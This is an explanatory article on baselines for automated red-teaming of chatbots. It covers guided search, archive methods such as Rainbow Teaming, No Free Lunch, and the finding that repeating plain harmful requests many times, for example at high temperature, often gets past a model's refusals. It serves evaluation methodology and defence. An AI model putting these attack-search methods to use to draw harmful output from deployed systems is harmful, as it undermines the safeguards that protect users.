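# Random and manually designed baselines in automated red-teaming

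## How search-based attack generators work and what a baseline is

Automated red-teaming uses a program to find inputs that make an AI system misbehave. NIST, the US standards agency, defines AI red-teaming in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in a system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. Testers can write inputs by hand, or they can write software that tries thousands of inputs and records which ones worked. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* that people apply the term to every sort of AI test, when it should refer to one phase of a broader search for failures.

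Reports on such software usually lead with a success rate, which is easy to misread. A program that makes a chatbot fail on 90 percent of the things it tried may have succeeded because its search is clever, or because the chatbot is so weak that anyone with the same number of attempts would have done as well. Telling these apart requires comparing the program with a baseline, which is the same effort with some part of the program taken out. To build a baseline, you therefore need to know what parts the program has.

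### Once round the loop

A hypothetical museum wants to know which of 100 facts about its building its chatbot will get wrong. The chatbot is the *target*, the system under test. A *goal* is one specific failure, such as a wrong answer about the year builders finished the clock tower (1874). The *generator* is the program or model that writes the questions, and each question sent to the target is a *candidate*. Questions must be fair, so a question with a false date planted in it does not count.

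The generator starts with seeds, which here are four ordinary wordings of the clock-tower question. It sends them to the target, and a *judge*, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each reply counts as a failure. Three replies give the correct year, 1874. The fourth question is long-winded and mentions a fire in 1869, and the target replies "in the early 1870s". The judge records no failure because this reply is vague but not wrong. The search needs a finer score than pass or fail, called the *fitness*, which the program uses to decide which candidates to keep and vary. Suppose a correct year scores 0, a vague answer 0.5 and a wrong year 1. The long-winded question then scores 0.5 and the other three score 0.

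Now the program selects parents. It takes the long-winded question and varies it by dropping a clause, changing the question word, or moving the mention of the fire to the front. It sends the new questions to the target, applies the judge and the fitness score again, and uses the best of the new batch as the next parents. On the eleventh query the target replies "1869", which is wrong, so the search has succeeded. If no question had worked, the loop would have stopped when it used up its *budget*, which the museum has set at 20 queries per fact.

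*Search Based Software Engineering*, a tutorial by Harman, McMinn and colleagues, describes the general form of this loop, the genetic algorithm. It includes crossover, a step the museum skipped, which combines pieces of two parents into a new candidate before mutation makes small random changes. Selection favors fitter candidates but still gives weak ones a chance, because a search that breeds only from its early leaders tends to get stuck near them. The oldest selection rule picks each candidate in proportion to its fitness, so candidate i has probability fᵢ / Σfⱼ. With the museum's four scores, this rule gives one question all of the probability after only four queries. Harman and colleagues relay roughly this complaint, that an early success can dominate the search. Later rules compare candidates by rank or in small tournaments, so that only the order of the scores matters.

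Only the fitness score makes this procedure better than random changes. On a fact where all four seeds score 0, the selection step has no basis for preferring one over another, so the program makes random changes until some reply scores above zero. The gain from searching therefore depends on whether near misses exist and whether the score registers them.

The museum can report an *attack success rate* (ASR) over all 100 facts, which is the share of goals that the judge counts as achieved. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming research, gives the usual formula as ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|, where D is the test set, Qᵢ is one adversarial query, and I equals 1 when the target complies and 0 otherwise. Studies determine I in different ways. Some check the reply for stock phrases of apology, while others ask a language model whether the attack worked. The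 rate also needs a rule for counting attempts. If each fact gets one question and one reply, the result is a one-shot success rate. Counting a fact as soon as any of 20 questions draws a wrong answer gives a best-of-20 rate, which is not comparable to a one-shot rate.

### Which parts a language model can take over

Each step of the loop can be a few lines of hand-written code. The variation step can swap in words from a list, and the judging step can apply a fixed rule. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a function that tests whether a reply contains a social security number. The museum could likewise search each reply for the string "1874". Such rules take little compute and are consistent, but they are brittle. The museum's rule would wrongly mark "three years after 1871" as a failure. Variation by hand-written code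 also has a weakness, since swapping words at random will mostly produce nonsense.

A language model can make the variations instead, because a tester can ask it for a shorter question, or a similar question on another topic, and get readable English back. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds its whole loop from language models. Most of the paper concerns unsafe replies, but it also includes a harmless version that searches for trivia questions a chatbot gets wrong. That version changes a question's length by telling the model to lengthen or shorten it.

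Judging was harder because the newly generated questions had no answer key. The researchers therefore put each question to both the target, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter version, which served as an oracle. A judge model then decided whether the question was factual and whether the oracle's answer was better. One question that passed asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, which the target gave as the USS Enterprise. Another asked where a famous equation for the strength of a celestial body's gravitational pull was first proposed. The target answered "Galileo" and the oracle "Cambridge", and the judge counted this as a full success too, though a human quiz setter would probably have rejected the question. A model judge can grade as many replies as the tester can pay for, but some of the successes it records will rest on similarly flawed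 questions.

The remaining part is planning, the choice of what kind of attack to try next. In the textbook loop, a person makes this choice in advance by writing the variation step. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a shift from single language models toward agents, which are programs that are built around a model and that plan, use tools and keep a memory between attempts. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts the methods by what they keep for reuse. Some keep prompts or a trained attacker model, while others keep an archive of attacks, a stock of strategies or entire attack programs. This sorting helps in designing a comparison because a baseline can remove whatever a method keeps. Producing the kept material also took earlier work, which a count of the final attempts omits.

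### The archive variant

A search that keeps building new candidates from its best ones often ends up with many copies of the same attack. Perez and colleagues saw this when they trained a question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward whatever earns reward. They rewarded the model for drawing offensive replies from a chatbot. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40 percent of its questions drew such a reply, and 78 percent of the questions contained the same word.

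Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, had already described an algorithm that avoids this by design. They call it MAP-Elites, and it comes from work on evolving robots and neural networks. The user picks a few features in which solutions should differ and cuts each feature into bins, so that every combination of bins is one cell of a grid, the archive. Each cell holds a single occupant, the fittest solution so far with those features. The algorithm goes as follows:

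1. Generate a number of random solutions, measure the features and the fitness of each, and file each in its cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's features and fitness. If the cell for those features is empty, or its occupant is less fit, the copy moves in. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2 until time or computing resources run out, or until the archive meets some condition, such as a certain share of filled cells.

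The museum's loop used fitness to select which questions became parents. MAP-Elites gives every occupant the same chance of becoming a parent and uses fitness only to select which solution keeps the cell. A baseline meant to remove fitness has to remove it from whichever step uses it.

In the trivia version of Rainbow Teaming, the features are the topic (ten of them), the question word (who, what, when or where) and the length in ten bins. A short "who" question about cooking competes only with other short "who" questions about cooking. The search starts from 256 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of quiz questions, and runs for 1,000 rounds. A question that the judge accepts gets fitness 1. A question that fails can still enter an empty cell with fitness 0.1, as a *stepping stone* that a later variation may turn into a success. Samvelyan and colleagues depart from the original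 algorithm by choosing the destination cell before writing the candidate, with a preference for cells where fitness is low, and telling the model which features to produce. No classifier checks afterwards that the candidate has them.

The case for an archive rests on the assumption that a question that works in one cell needs only a small change to work in another. This assumption is about the target and could be false. Samvelyan and colleagues tested it by comparing their method with one version that ignored the archive and another that varied candidates only within their own cells.

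An archive also changes what the ASR measures. In the safety experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, about 92 percent of the 100 prompts in the final archive succeeded. Those prompts were selected over 2,000 rounds, with at least 16 candidates in each. The 92 percent is the share of archive cells that hold a successful prompt, and a reader can infer almost nothing from it about how often a single attempt works.

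These methods are all recent. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published an early large set of attacks written by a language model. Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described the manual counterpart at Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks and rated their own success from 0 to 4. In 2024, Rainbow Teaming adapted archive search to prompts. By April 2026, *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used a coding agent to rewrite the attack program itself and a fixed test harness to score each version.

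### What a baseline is

A baseline shows what the tester would have found at the same cost without a particular component, whether small or large. Removing the archive from Rainbow Teaming tests how much memory helps, and removing the fitness score tests how much guidance helps. Removing the whole program tests whether a person with the same money would have done as well. When the comparison arm is the original method rerun with one part missing, researchers call it an *ablation*.

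People often overlook the requirement that a baseline use the same resources as the search, and whether it does depends on the unit of measurement. One round of Rainbow Teaming's safety search takes seven model calls: two to vary the prompt, one to the target, and four to the judge. Suppose an unguided baseline writes its prompts the same way but doesn't call the judge during the run. It gets one try per round of the search if both methods get equal numbers of target queries, but more than two if they get equal numbers of model calls, excluding the final scoring that both need.

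Mouret and Clune included a random sampling arm in their own tests. On a task where small neural networks had to recognize patterns, they compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, a conventional evolutionary algorithm and a search that rewards novelty. They gave each method the same number of fitness evaluations and ran it 20 times from fresh random seeds. MAP-Elites did best on all four of their measures. Random sampling came second on coverage, the share of fillable cells that a method managed to fill. They describe these data as preliminary. Still, without the random arm, they could not have seen that two guided methods did worse than an unguided one on a measure a tester might well care about.

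Three baselines recur in work on attack generators: repeated sampling, random generation and manual design. In the museum, with 20 queries per fact for every arm, they might come out like this (the results are invented):

| Arm | What the target receives | Facts answered wrongly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | the plain question, 20 times unchanged | 41 |
| Random generation | 20 rewordings drawn by chance | 55 |
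| Manual design | 20 questions by a quiz writer | 58 |
| Guided search | 20 questions chosen with the help of fitness | 60 |

The other rows show that most of the 60 errors can be explained without the search. The target gets 41 facts wrong if someone just keeps asking, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Rewording adds 14 more. The fitness score, which is what makes the method a search, accounts for the remaining five, and with only 100 facts even those could be chance.

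Random generation can produce coherent questions. Perez and colleagues gave a language model a one-line instruction and had it write half a million questions with no feedback from a fitness score. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7 percent of them, or 18,444 questions. In another arm, they added five of the earlier questions to the instruction as examples, drawn with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive and T is 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was thus about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as an example as one with r = 0.1. This arm drew offensive replies more often. Comparing the two arms does not quite isolate the effect of fitness, though, because only the second had examples to imitate. An additional arm with five examples drawn uniformly from the pool would have controlled for this.

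As a manually designed baseline, Perez and colleagues used 2,598 questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier data set, and they scored the same number from each automated method. One of the models trained by reinforcement learning matched the human questions in both difficulty and variety. It had a head start because its training began from a model that had already learned from failures in the half-million pool. Comparing equal numbers of questions does not account for the computation used to generate that pool and train on it, or for the human writers' wages.

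## Why guided search must be compared with unguided search

The museum's guided search beat its random arm by only five facts. A different chatbot or a different score could have widened, closed or reversed that gap, and nobody can tell which from a description of the algorithm. A guided search needs both near misses that the score can register and variations that usually preserve what made a candidate promising.

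### Slopes and plateaus

Suppose a wording of the clock-tower question has three parts (the opening, a background detail and the length) with ten options each, and only one of the 1,000 possible wordings draws a wrong year. If the judge returns only pass or fail, the other 999 score 0. Trying the wordings in any order takes about 500 queries on average, and 20 queries find the right one 2 percent of the time. Suppose instead that each correct part makes the reply a little vaguer, and that the fitness score rises with the vagueness. The program can then vary one part at a time and keep whatever raises the score. This takes one query for the starting point and at most nine more for each part, for a maximum of 28.

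Researchers describe this difference using a *fitness landscape*. Candidates that differ by one small change are neighbors, and each candidate's height is its fitness. The search can follow a slope, or gradient, where heights change gradually, but it is on a plateau where all the neighbors have the same height.

A yes/no judge gives every failed question the same score, so the search starts in the same position as on a fact whose four seeds all score 0. The museum's program also stops working on a fact at its first success, so with a yes/no judge every score it uses to pick a parent is 0. The program is then a random generator that costs as much to run as a guided one. It can still beat another random generator if its variation step writes better questions, but a random arm with the same variation step would share that gain. A yes/no judge can still guide a search that carries candidates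 over from one goal to another, as Rainbow Teaming's archive does, because a success on one goal can become a parent for the next.

Even a finely graded score doesn't help if variation destroys progress. A language model told to shorten a question, for example, may also remove the phrase that confused the target. Randomness in the target's replies causes a similar problem. If the long-winded question gets the answer "in the early 1870s" one time in ten and "1874" otherwise, its score of 0.5 was mostly luck, and variations of it start with almost no advantage.

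Gay (2010), in *A Baseline Method For Search-Based Software Engineering*, lists four properties to look for in a problem before applying search to it: a large search space, evaluation that takes little computation, "approximate continuity" and no known best solution. Gay treats continuity as desirable rather than essential, so search can still be applied to a problem that lacks it. Gay also observes that researchers in the field often ran a random search as a "sanity measure" but had no agreed baseline, and argues that a baseline should be competitive as well as simple.

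By that standard, random search may be too weak a baseline. Gay's own candidate is KEYS2, a simple greedy method that looks for the few variables that matter most and fixes those first. On the most complex of a set of NASA planning models, it ran almost four times faster than a genetic algorithm, with results of competitive quality. Unlike a comparison with random search, a comparison with a simple guided method like KEYS2 can show what a more complex method adds beyond the use of fitness.

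### What No Free Lunch proves

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method has an advantage over chance on every problem. Their setting has a finite set of candidates, a finite set of scores, and a function f that assigns a score to each candidate. At each step an algorithm uses the scores so far to pick a candidate it has not yet tried. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

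Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is one particular sequence of m scores, P is the probability that the algorithm obtains that sequence, and the sum runs over every possible f. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both algorithms. One of them can be random search. One can even be a method that always moves downhill when the aim is to find the highest point.

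For example, if there are three questions, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible scoring functions. If the program tries A and gets a 1, four functions remain. B and C each score 1 in two of those four, so the result for A gives no reason to try B before C. The same is true if A scores 0. This reasoning also holds at every later step and for any number of candidates.

The result depends on giving all eight functions equal weight, and real problems are not distributed that way. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, informally sorts functions into three groups. Some have a structure that points toward good candidates, and some have a similar structure that points away from them. By far the largest group has effectively no structure, and on these functions an ordinary algorithm does about as well as random search.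 Under equal weighting, an algorithm's gains on helpful functions must balance its losses on deceptive ones. A tester whose targets include few deceptive functions keeps most of the gains.

Later work showed that the averages are equal only if the set of functions is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a function's scores among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* adds that every function in the set must be equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, gave a formula for the number of closed sets. For yes/no functions of three binary inputs, 511 of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possible sets are closed. McDermott considers this count irrelevant, because nobody draws real problems at random from all possible sets.

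Igel and Toussaint's argument from steepness is more useful. Suppose that neighboring candidates never differ by the full range of scores in any function of interest. Some shuffle of the scores among candidates would put a best and a worst candidate side by side, so the set of functions is not closed under such shuffling, and an algorithm can beat chance on it. A yes/no score cannot meet this condition, because it changes by its full range wherever a failure lies next to a non-failure. Failures might still lie in clumps, which would favor spreading the early attempts widely, but choosing parents by fitness does not do this.

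The theorem also assumes that algorithms never try the same candidate twice, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting candidates breaks the theorem's conditions. A chatbot fits the assumptions even less well, because the same question can score differently the second time. The theorem is therefore not evidence that attack search is futile.

The remaining dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Wolpert and Macready hold that an algorithm must reflect known structure in the problem, and that assuming some unspecified structure does not justify choosing a particular algorithm. They also warn against generalizing from results on a few sample problems. McDermott replies that generic algorithms may already suit the problems people care about, and that researchers can often ignore the no-free-lunch theorem. This seems right as a defense of using evolutionary search at all,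 but it does not show that a particular attack generator suits a particular chatbot, because whether a search can reach failures through gradual improvements depends on the chatbot.

Wolpert and Macready propose random search as a benchmark that an algorithm should beat before anyone says it worked well on a particular problem. If a share Ω of all candidates falls short of some level, then m random draws all fall short with a probability of about Ωᵐ. Suppose 5 percent of the possible wordings of a question about some fact draw a wrong answer from a chatbot. Then 20 random draws all miss with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so at least one succeeds 64 percent of the time. A guided search that succeeds on 64 percent of such facts in 20 tries has done no better than random search. Wolpert and Macready also suggest repeating the comparison during a run. Each time the search improves on its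 best score, the tester compares the number of steps this took with the average number random search would have needed to improve on the same score. Nobody knows Ω for a chatbot in advance, so the tester has to run random search to estimate it.

### A thousand Java classes

Software testers have measured how much fitness adds to a search. A test generator writes short programs that call the code under test, with the goal of executing every *branch*, meaning each true or false outcome of a condition. In *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?*, Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2018) drew 1,000 Java classes (units of a program) from 110 open-source projects. They dropped 25 for reasons such as having no testable methods, and ran four search methods on the other 975. Each method ran in the same tool, EvoSuite, for two minutes per class, with 100 repetitions.

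Two of the methods were evolutionary, a genetic algorithm and a method modeled on chemical reactions. The other two generated tests at random and saved any test that reached a new branch. Both evolutionary methods and one of the random methods used *seeding*, which means copying numbers and strings from the code under test and trying them as inputs. Seeding helps when a branch runs only for one particular value that a random draw would almost never produce.

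| Method | Uses fitness | Uses seeding | Average branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | yes | yes | 69.10% |
| Chemical reaction optimization | yes | yes | 68.87% |
| Seeded random search | no | yes | 68.76% |
| Pure random search | no | no | 65.22% |

Evolution added a third of a percentage point to seeded random search, while seeding added three and a half points to pure random search, about ten times as much. If the researchers had compared the seeded genetic algorithm only with pure random search, they could have credited evolution with nearly four points, most of which came from copying constants. The genetic algorithm and seeded random search did not differ significantly on 78 percent of the classes. On the rest, the genetic algorithm was significantly better on 114 and worse on 103.

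The explanation is that most branches don't give the search a gradient to follow. EvoSuite scores a missed branch by how far the test was from reaching it. If the branch opens when a equals b, the distance is |a − b|, so a test with a = 5 and b = 6 scores better than one with a = 5 and b = 900. But many conditions only check whether something is true or whether an object exists. Their distance is either 0 or 1, so every test that fails the condition gets the same score. Of the 11,632 branches that Shamshiri and colleagues counted in the compiled code, only 3,631 (31 percent) were of a type that could offer a gradient.

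The two methods nearly tied overall, but their results differed when the researchers scored the two kinds of branch separately. On gradient branches, the genetic algorithm was significantly better than seeded random search on 105 classes and worse on 23. On plateau branches, it was better on 90 and worse on 129. If fitness were merely uninformative on a plateau, one would expect a tie there. Shamshiri and colleagues conjecture that the evolutionary methods lose diversity because they spend their time near existing tests, which doesn't help on a plateau, while random search keeps producing unrelated ones.

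With more time, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, reaching 69.81 percent coverage after ten minutes, compared with 68.95 percent for seeded random search. Many classes were also too easy to separate the methods, with the genetic algorithm fully covering 390 and seeded random search 402. The study measured coverage rather than bugs, in one language and with one tool. In earlier comparisons on procedural code, where functions tend to be larger and take more inputs, guided search had performed better every time. The result shows that the size of the genetic algorithm's advantage depended on how many goals gave the search a gradient to follow. The researchers found this out by also running random search with the same seeding.

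An attack generator with a yes/no judge resembles a plateau branch, and one with a graded judge may resemble a gradient branch. The analogy is loose, but at least one red-teaming result fits it. EvoTox, an evolutionary tool that uses a graded toxicity score to search for prompts that draw toxic replies, clearly outperformed its random baseline.

### Simple baselines for program search

EvoSuite makes its variations with fixed rules. In *code evolution*, a language model makes them, as in many recent attack generators. The model rewrites earlier programs, and a score helps decide which ones to build on. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested such systems against two baselines that use the same kind of model in much simpler ways.

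*Independent sampling* sends the language model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. *Conditioned sampling* works in batches. On the mathematical problems, the model writes 20 programs per batch, and the prompt for each program after the first batch includes three programs drawn at random from those in the previous batch that ran without crashing. The process restarts after ten batches. Neither baseline picks parents by fitness, but independent sampling is the stricter random baseline because conditioned sampling shows the model the score of each example and excludes programs that crash.

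| Task | Budget for each method | Rival system | Independent sampling matched or beat it on | Conditioned sampling matched or beat it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 problems |
| Machine learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimization | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

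In the mathematical problems, a program has to output numbers that meet certain conditions. In one problem, the numbers are the positions and sizes of 26 circles that must fit into a square without overlapping, and the goal is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A short script can check the answer exactly. ShinkaEvolve, the main system used for comparison, is open source and has tens of settings, while conditioned sampling has three and independent sampling has none. All methods used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

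"Matched or beat" is a generous description because it counts ties, and all three methods reached the same bound on two of the nine problems. Without those ties, independent sampling won two problems and lost five, while conditioned sampling won four and lost three. Their average ranks were 2.3 and 1.8, compared with 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve. These results suggest that conditioned sampling was about level with ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling was somewhat behind, which is still a weak result for such a complex system. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A second run could have changed several of the close results in either direction. They also tuned ShinkaEvolve a little in its favor, since it was not competitive with the baselines at its default settings.

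How a person set up the problem often mattered more than the method. On one problem, which was to lower a bound known as the uncertainty inequality, all three methods reached 0.3521, compared with the previous best of 0.3523. After the researchers rewrote the problem so that a program could search a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482.

Hints in the prompt had a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as where to put the larger circles. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a plain prompt. Six runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but they are enough to show the danger of giving only one arm a prompt that contains expertise. Giving both arms the same expert prompt does not fully solve the problem. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's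 hints to the two baselines, both found worse packings than they had without hints. The researchers suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. For the main comparison, they gave every method the same minimal prompt.

### When the search selects luck

In another task, the programs were *scaffolds*, which organize up to ten language model calls to answer a question. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Each method generated scaffolds and tested them on the 30 questions from 2024 (the validation set), and the best one was then tested on the 2025 questions. Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling, limited to 50 tested scaffolds, with ShinkaEvolve and another system, ADAS.

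Every automatically chosen scaffold, including the one from independent sampling, lost more than 10 percent in accuracy between validation and test. All of them did worse on the test than a hand-designed scaffold that samples several answers to each question and takes the most common one. That scaffold lost only about 5 percent. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but this would not explain why the automatically chosen scaffolds lost more.

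Selection on a noisy score does explain it. Each scaffold's validation score came from 90 attempts, three per question. If 50 scaffolds all had a true accuracy of 40 percent and the attempts were independent, each scaffold's measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of the 50 would appear 11 or 12 points better than it was. When a search tests many candidates and reports the score used to pick the winner, luck will inflate that score.

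The researchers then retested the chosen scaffolds ten times, and the validation scores fell. They also computed the *probability of improvement*, the chance that one run of the first method's scaffold scores higher than one run of the second's, with a tie counting as half. It was 0.49 for ShinkaEvolve against independent sampling, where 0.5 means no difference. When they added a second stage to independent sampling that retested the most promising scaffolds more times, it picked one that did about as well as the handmade scaffold with ten votes. Using queries to measure scaffolds more accurately improved the result more than using a more sophisticated search method had.

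The clearest evidence against independent sampling comes from the machine learning competitions, where it matched AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two of ten. Programs for these tasks almost never ran at the first attempt, so the researchers had to add a debugging step to both baselines before they could compete. When an error message shows what to fix, a method that uses feedback has an advantage over one that starts again. AIDE is also simpler than some other code evolution systems, so conditioned sampling's six out of ten does not show how it would compare with the most elaborate ones.

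None of these experiments involved attacking a chatbot, so applying their findings to attack generation is an inference. In both settings, a language model writes variations, a score ranks them, and earlier candidates go back into the prompt. The effect of selecting on a noisy score should also carry over, since chatbots reply partly at random. But a mathematical checker is exact and usually gives a graded score, while a judge of chatbot replies makes mistakes and may only give a yes-or-no verdict. Language models have also seen many optimization programs in training, so an independent draw is often decent. Against a target that resists nearly everything, independent draws might all fail, and a good graded score could then help more than it did in these experiments. The results suggest that a simple baseline might do well in red-teaming, but they don't provide an estimate of how well.

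### When chance finds what the search misses

Besides measuring what fitness adds, the random arm can show that a search is broken. If both arms can send the same kinds of candidates on the same budget, the guided arm should do at least as well as the random arm, apart from luck. When random draws repeatedly find failures that the guided search misses, the search has a fault, and its low success rate is not evidence that the target is safe.

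This check comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker slightly alters a picture's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it. The standard attack calculates which small changes would most increase the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defenses that seemed to withstand such attacks. Many of them had only made the calculation useless, and other attacks could still find altered pictures that the classifier mislabeled. One warning sign the paper describes is that random sampling finds such pictures where the standard attack does not, within the same limits on how much a picture may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends random search as a routine check for anyone who claims that a defense works.

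The Java experiments contain a fault of this sort and a partial repair. Random search kept every test that reached a new branch. The genetic algorithm returned only its best set of tests at the end, so it could lose branches it had reached earlier in the run. Its fitness score also kept counting branches it had already covered. When Shamshiri and colleagues gave it an archive of successful tests and removed covered branches from the score, the number of classes on which it did significantly worse than seeded random search fell from 103 to 75. For plateau branches alone, the number fell from 129 to 83. Without random search for comparison, the original 69.10 percent would not have revealed a problem.

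ShinkaEvolve's losses on eight of the ten combinatorial problems raise a similar suspicion. Gideoni and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not test either. The system sometimes edits part of a file instead of rewriting the whole, which may waste some of its 50 programs. It also works strictly in sequence, so a poor early choice can commit it to a poor path.

Totals can hide a fault of this kind. The museum's guided search found 60 wrong answers and its random arm found 55, but suppose that only 46 of the facts were the same in both arms. The random arm then exposed nine facts that the search missed. The museum should rerun both arms on those nine with fresh random seeds, because some of the random arm's successes will have been lucky. If the random arm keeps succeeding and the search keeps failing, the museum should check the search's records for the cause. Because a vague reply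 scores 0.5, the program might be finding a question that makes the chatbot vague, spending the rest of its 20 queries on variations of it, and never getting a wrong year.

The comparison is informative only when random search finds attacks. Successful attacks can be so rare that random search would need an enormous number of tries to find one, as is often the case with small changes to images. If random search finds nothing, the result is then equally consistent with a sound guided search and a robust target, or with a broken guided search and a weak target.

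## Repeating the plain request many times as a baseline

The first arm in the museum's comparison is the simplest unguided one. It sends the plain request K times, word for word. This *repeated-sampling baseline* takes a few lines of code and measures how much of an attack's success comes from having many tries.

### From one goal to many

Let p be the probability that one attempt achieves a particular goal. The attempt misses with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

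1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

At p = 1 percent, 50 attempts succeed about 40 percent of the time. For n goals with different probabilities pᵢ, the expected best-of-K success rate is the average over the goals:

ASR(K) = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ

The one-shot rate is the average of the pᵢ, and it does not determine this sum. For example, two hypothetical chatbots could both have a one-shot rate of 2.55 percent, one with p = 2.55 percent on every goal and the other with p = 5 percent on half of the goals and 0.1 percent on the other half.

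| Attempts per goal (K) | Every goal at 2.55% | Half at 5%, half at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55% | 2.55% |
| 10 | 23% | 21% |
| 50 | 73% | 49% |
| 200 | 99% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

After 50 attempts, the second chatbot has failed on about 92 percent of its easier goals and 5 percent of its harder ones. More attempts on the easier goals add almost no failures, while the harder goals need hundreds of attempts.

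For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when all goals are equally hard. It is lowest when the target always fails on some goals and never on the rest, because repeating the request then makes no difference. A one-shot rate of 2.55 percent could therefore correspond to any best-of-50 rate from 2.55 to 73 percent, so the repeated-sampling baseline has to be run to be known.

Real goals differ in difficulty. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, repeating each request under 20 combinations of settings and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers, and the rest got the same verdict all 20 times.

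### Many tries against one

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023). Huang's method keeps the request unchanged and varies the target's decoding settings, which control how it picks each next word. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, its ASR was 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an attack that refines its candidates over 500 optimization steps. But Huang's method drew 392 replies per request (eight in each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The other attack got only one reply, to its final candidate.

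A request with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two numbers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which takes the best of 392 of the 500 candidates that the rival method produced along the way.

They also tested whether the settings mattered. For each of 100 plain requests, they drew 49 replies in each of the 49 settings to compare one reply with the best of 49 at a fixed setting. The one-shot rate on the 13B model stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

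*Temperature* controls how random the model's word choices are. The model gives each possible next word a score z and picks it with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one word scores 2 points above another, the odds in its favor are about 55 to 1 at T = 0.5, 7 to 1 at T = 1 and under 3 to 1 at T = 2. In the replication, a higher temperature lowered p for many requests but raised it from zero for others. The average p hardly changed, but the requests became more alike in difficulty, which raises a best-of-K rate.

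Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a larger study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 attack methods on eight models. That study gave each attack about 50 tries per goal but the plain request only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain request had a success rate of 0.31, and the best attack reached 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. Most of the other published attacks on this model had scored below 0.6.

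The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the five-point gap could easily shrink, grow or reverse under a shared judge, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most replies. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and many of the requests were mild. The researchers reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found only one where a compliant answer would clearly break the policy. Repetition would probably have succeeded less often on harder requests.

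Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a second test on the same model at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent each of 50 plain requests 100 times and used a judge model to check whether each reply was specific and convincing. The judge rated none of the requests as successful with one reply and half as successful with 100. An informal check by hand put the second figure at about 42 percent.

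The score of zero is consistent with a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance were 0.7 percent for every request, all 50 first attempts would fail about 70 percent of the time, yet 100 attempts per request would succeed at least once on about half of the requests. Under the same judge, the best of eight attacks on this model scored 30 percent. Those attacks drew at most 25 replies per request, so repetition has not beaten them with the same number of replies. But they look much better against a baseline of zero than they would against the plain request repeated as many times. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified request the same generation settings and the same number of replies as the attack.

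### Random changes on each attempt

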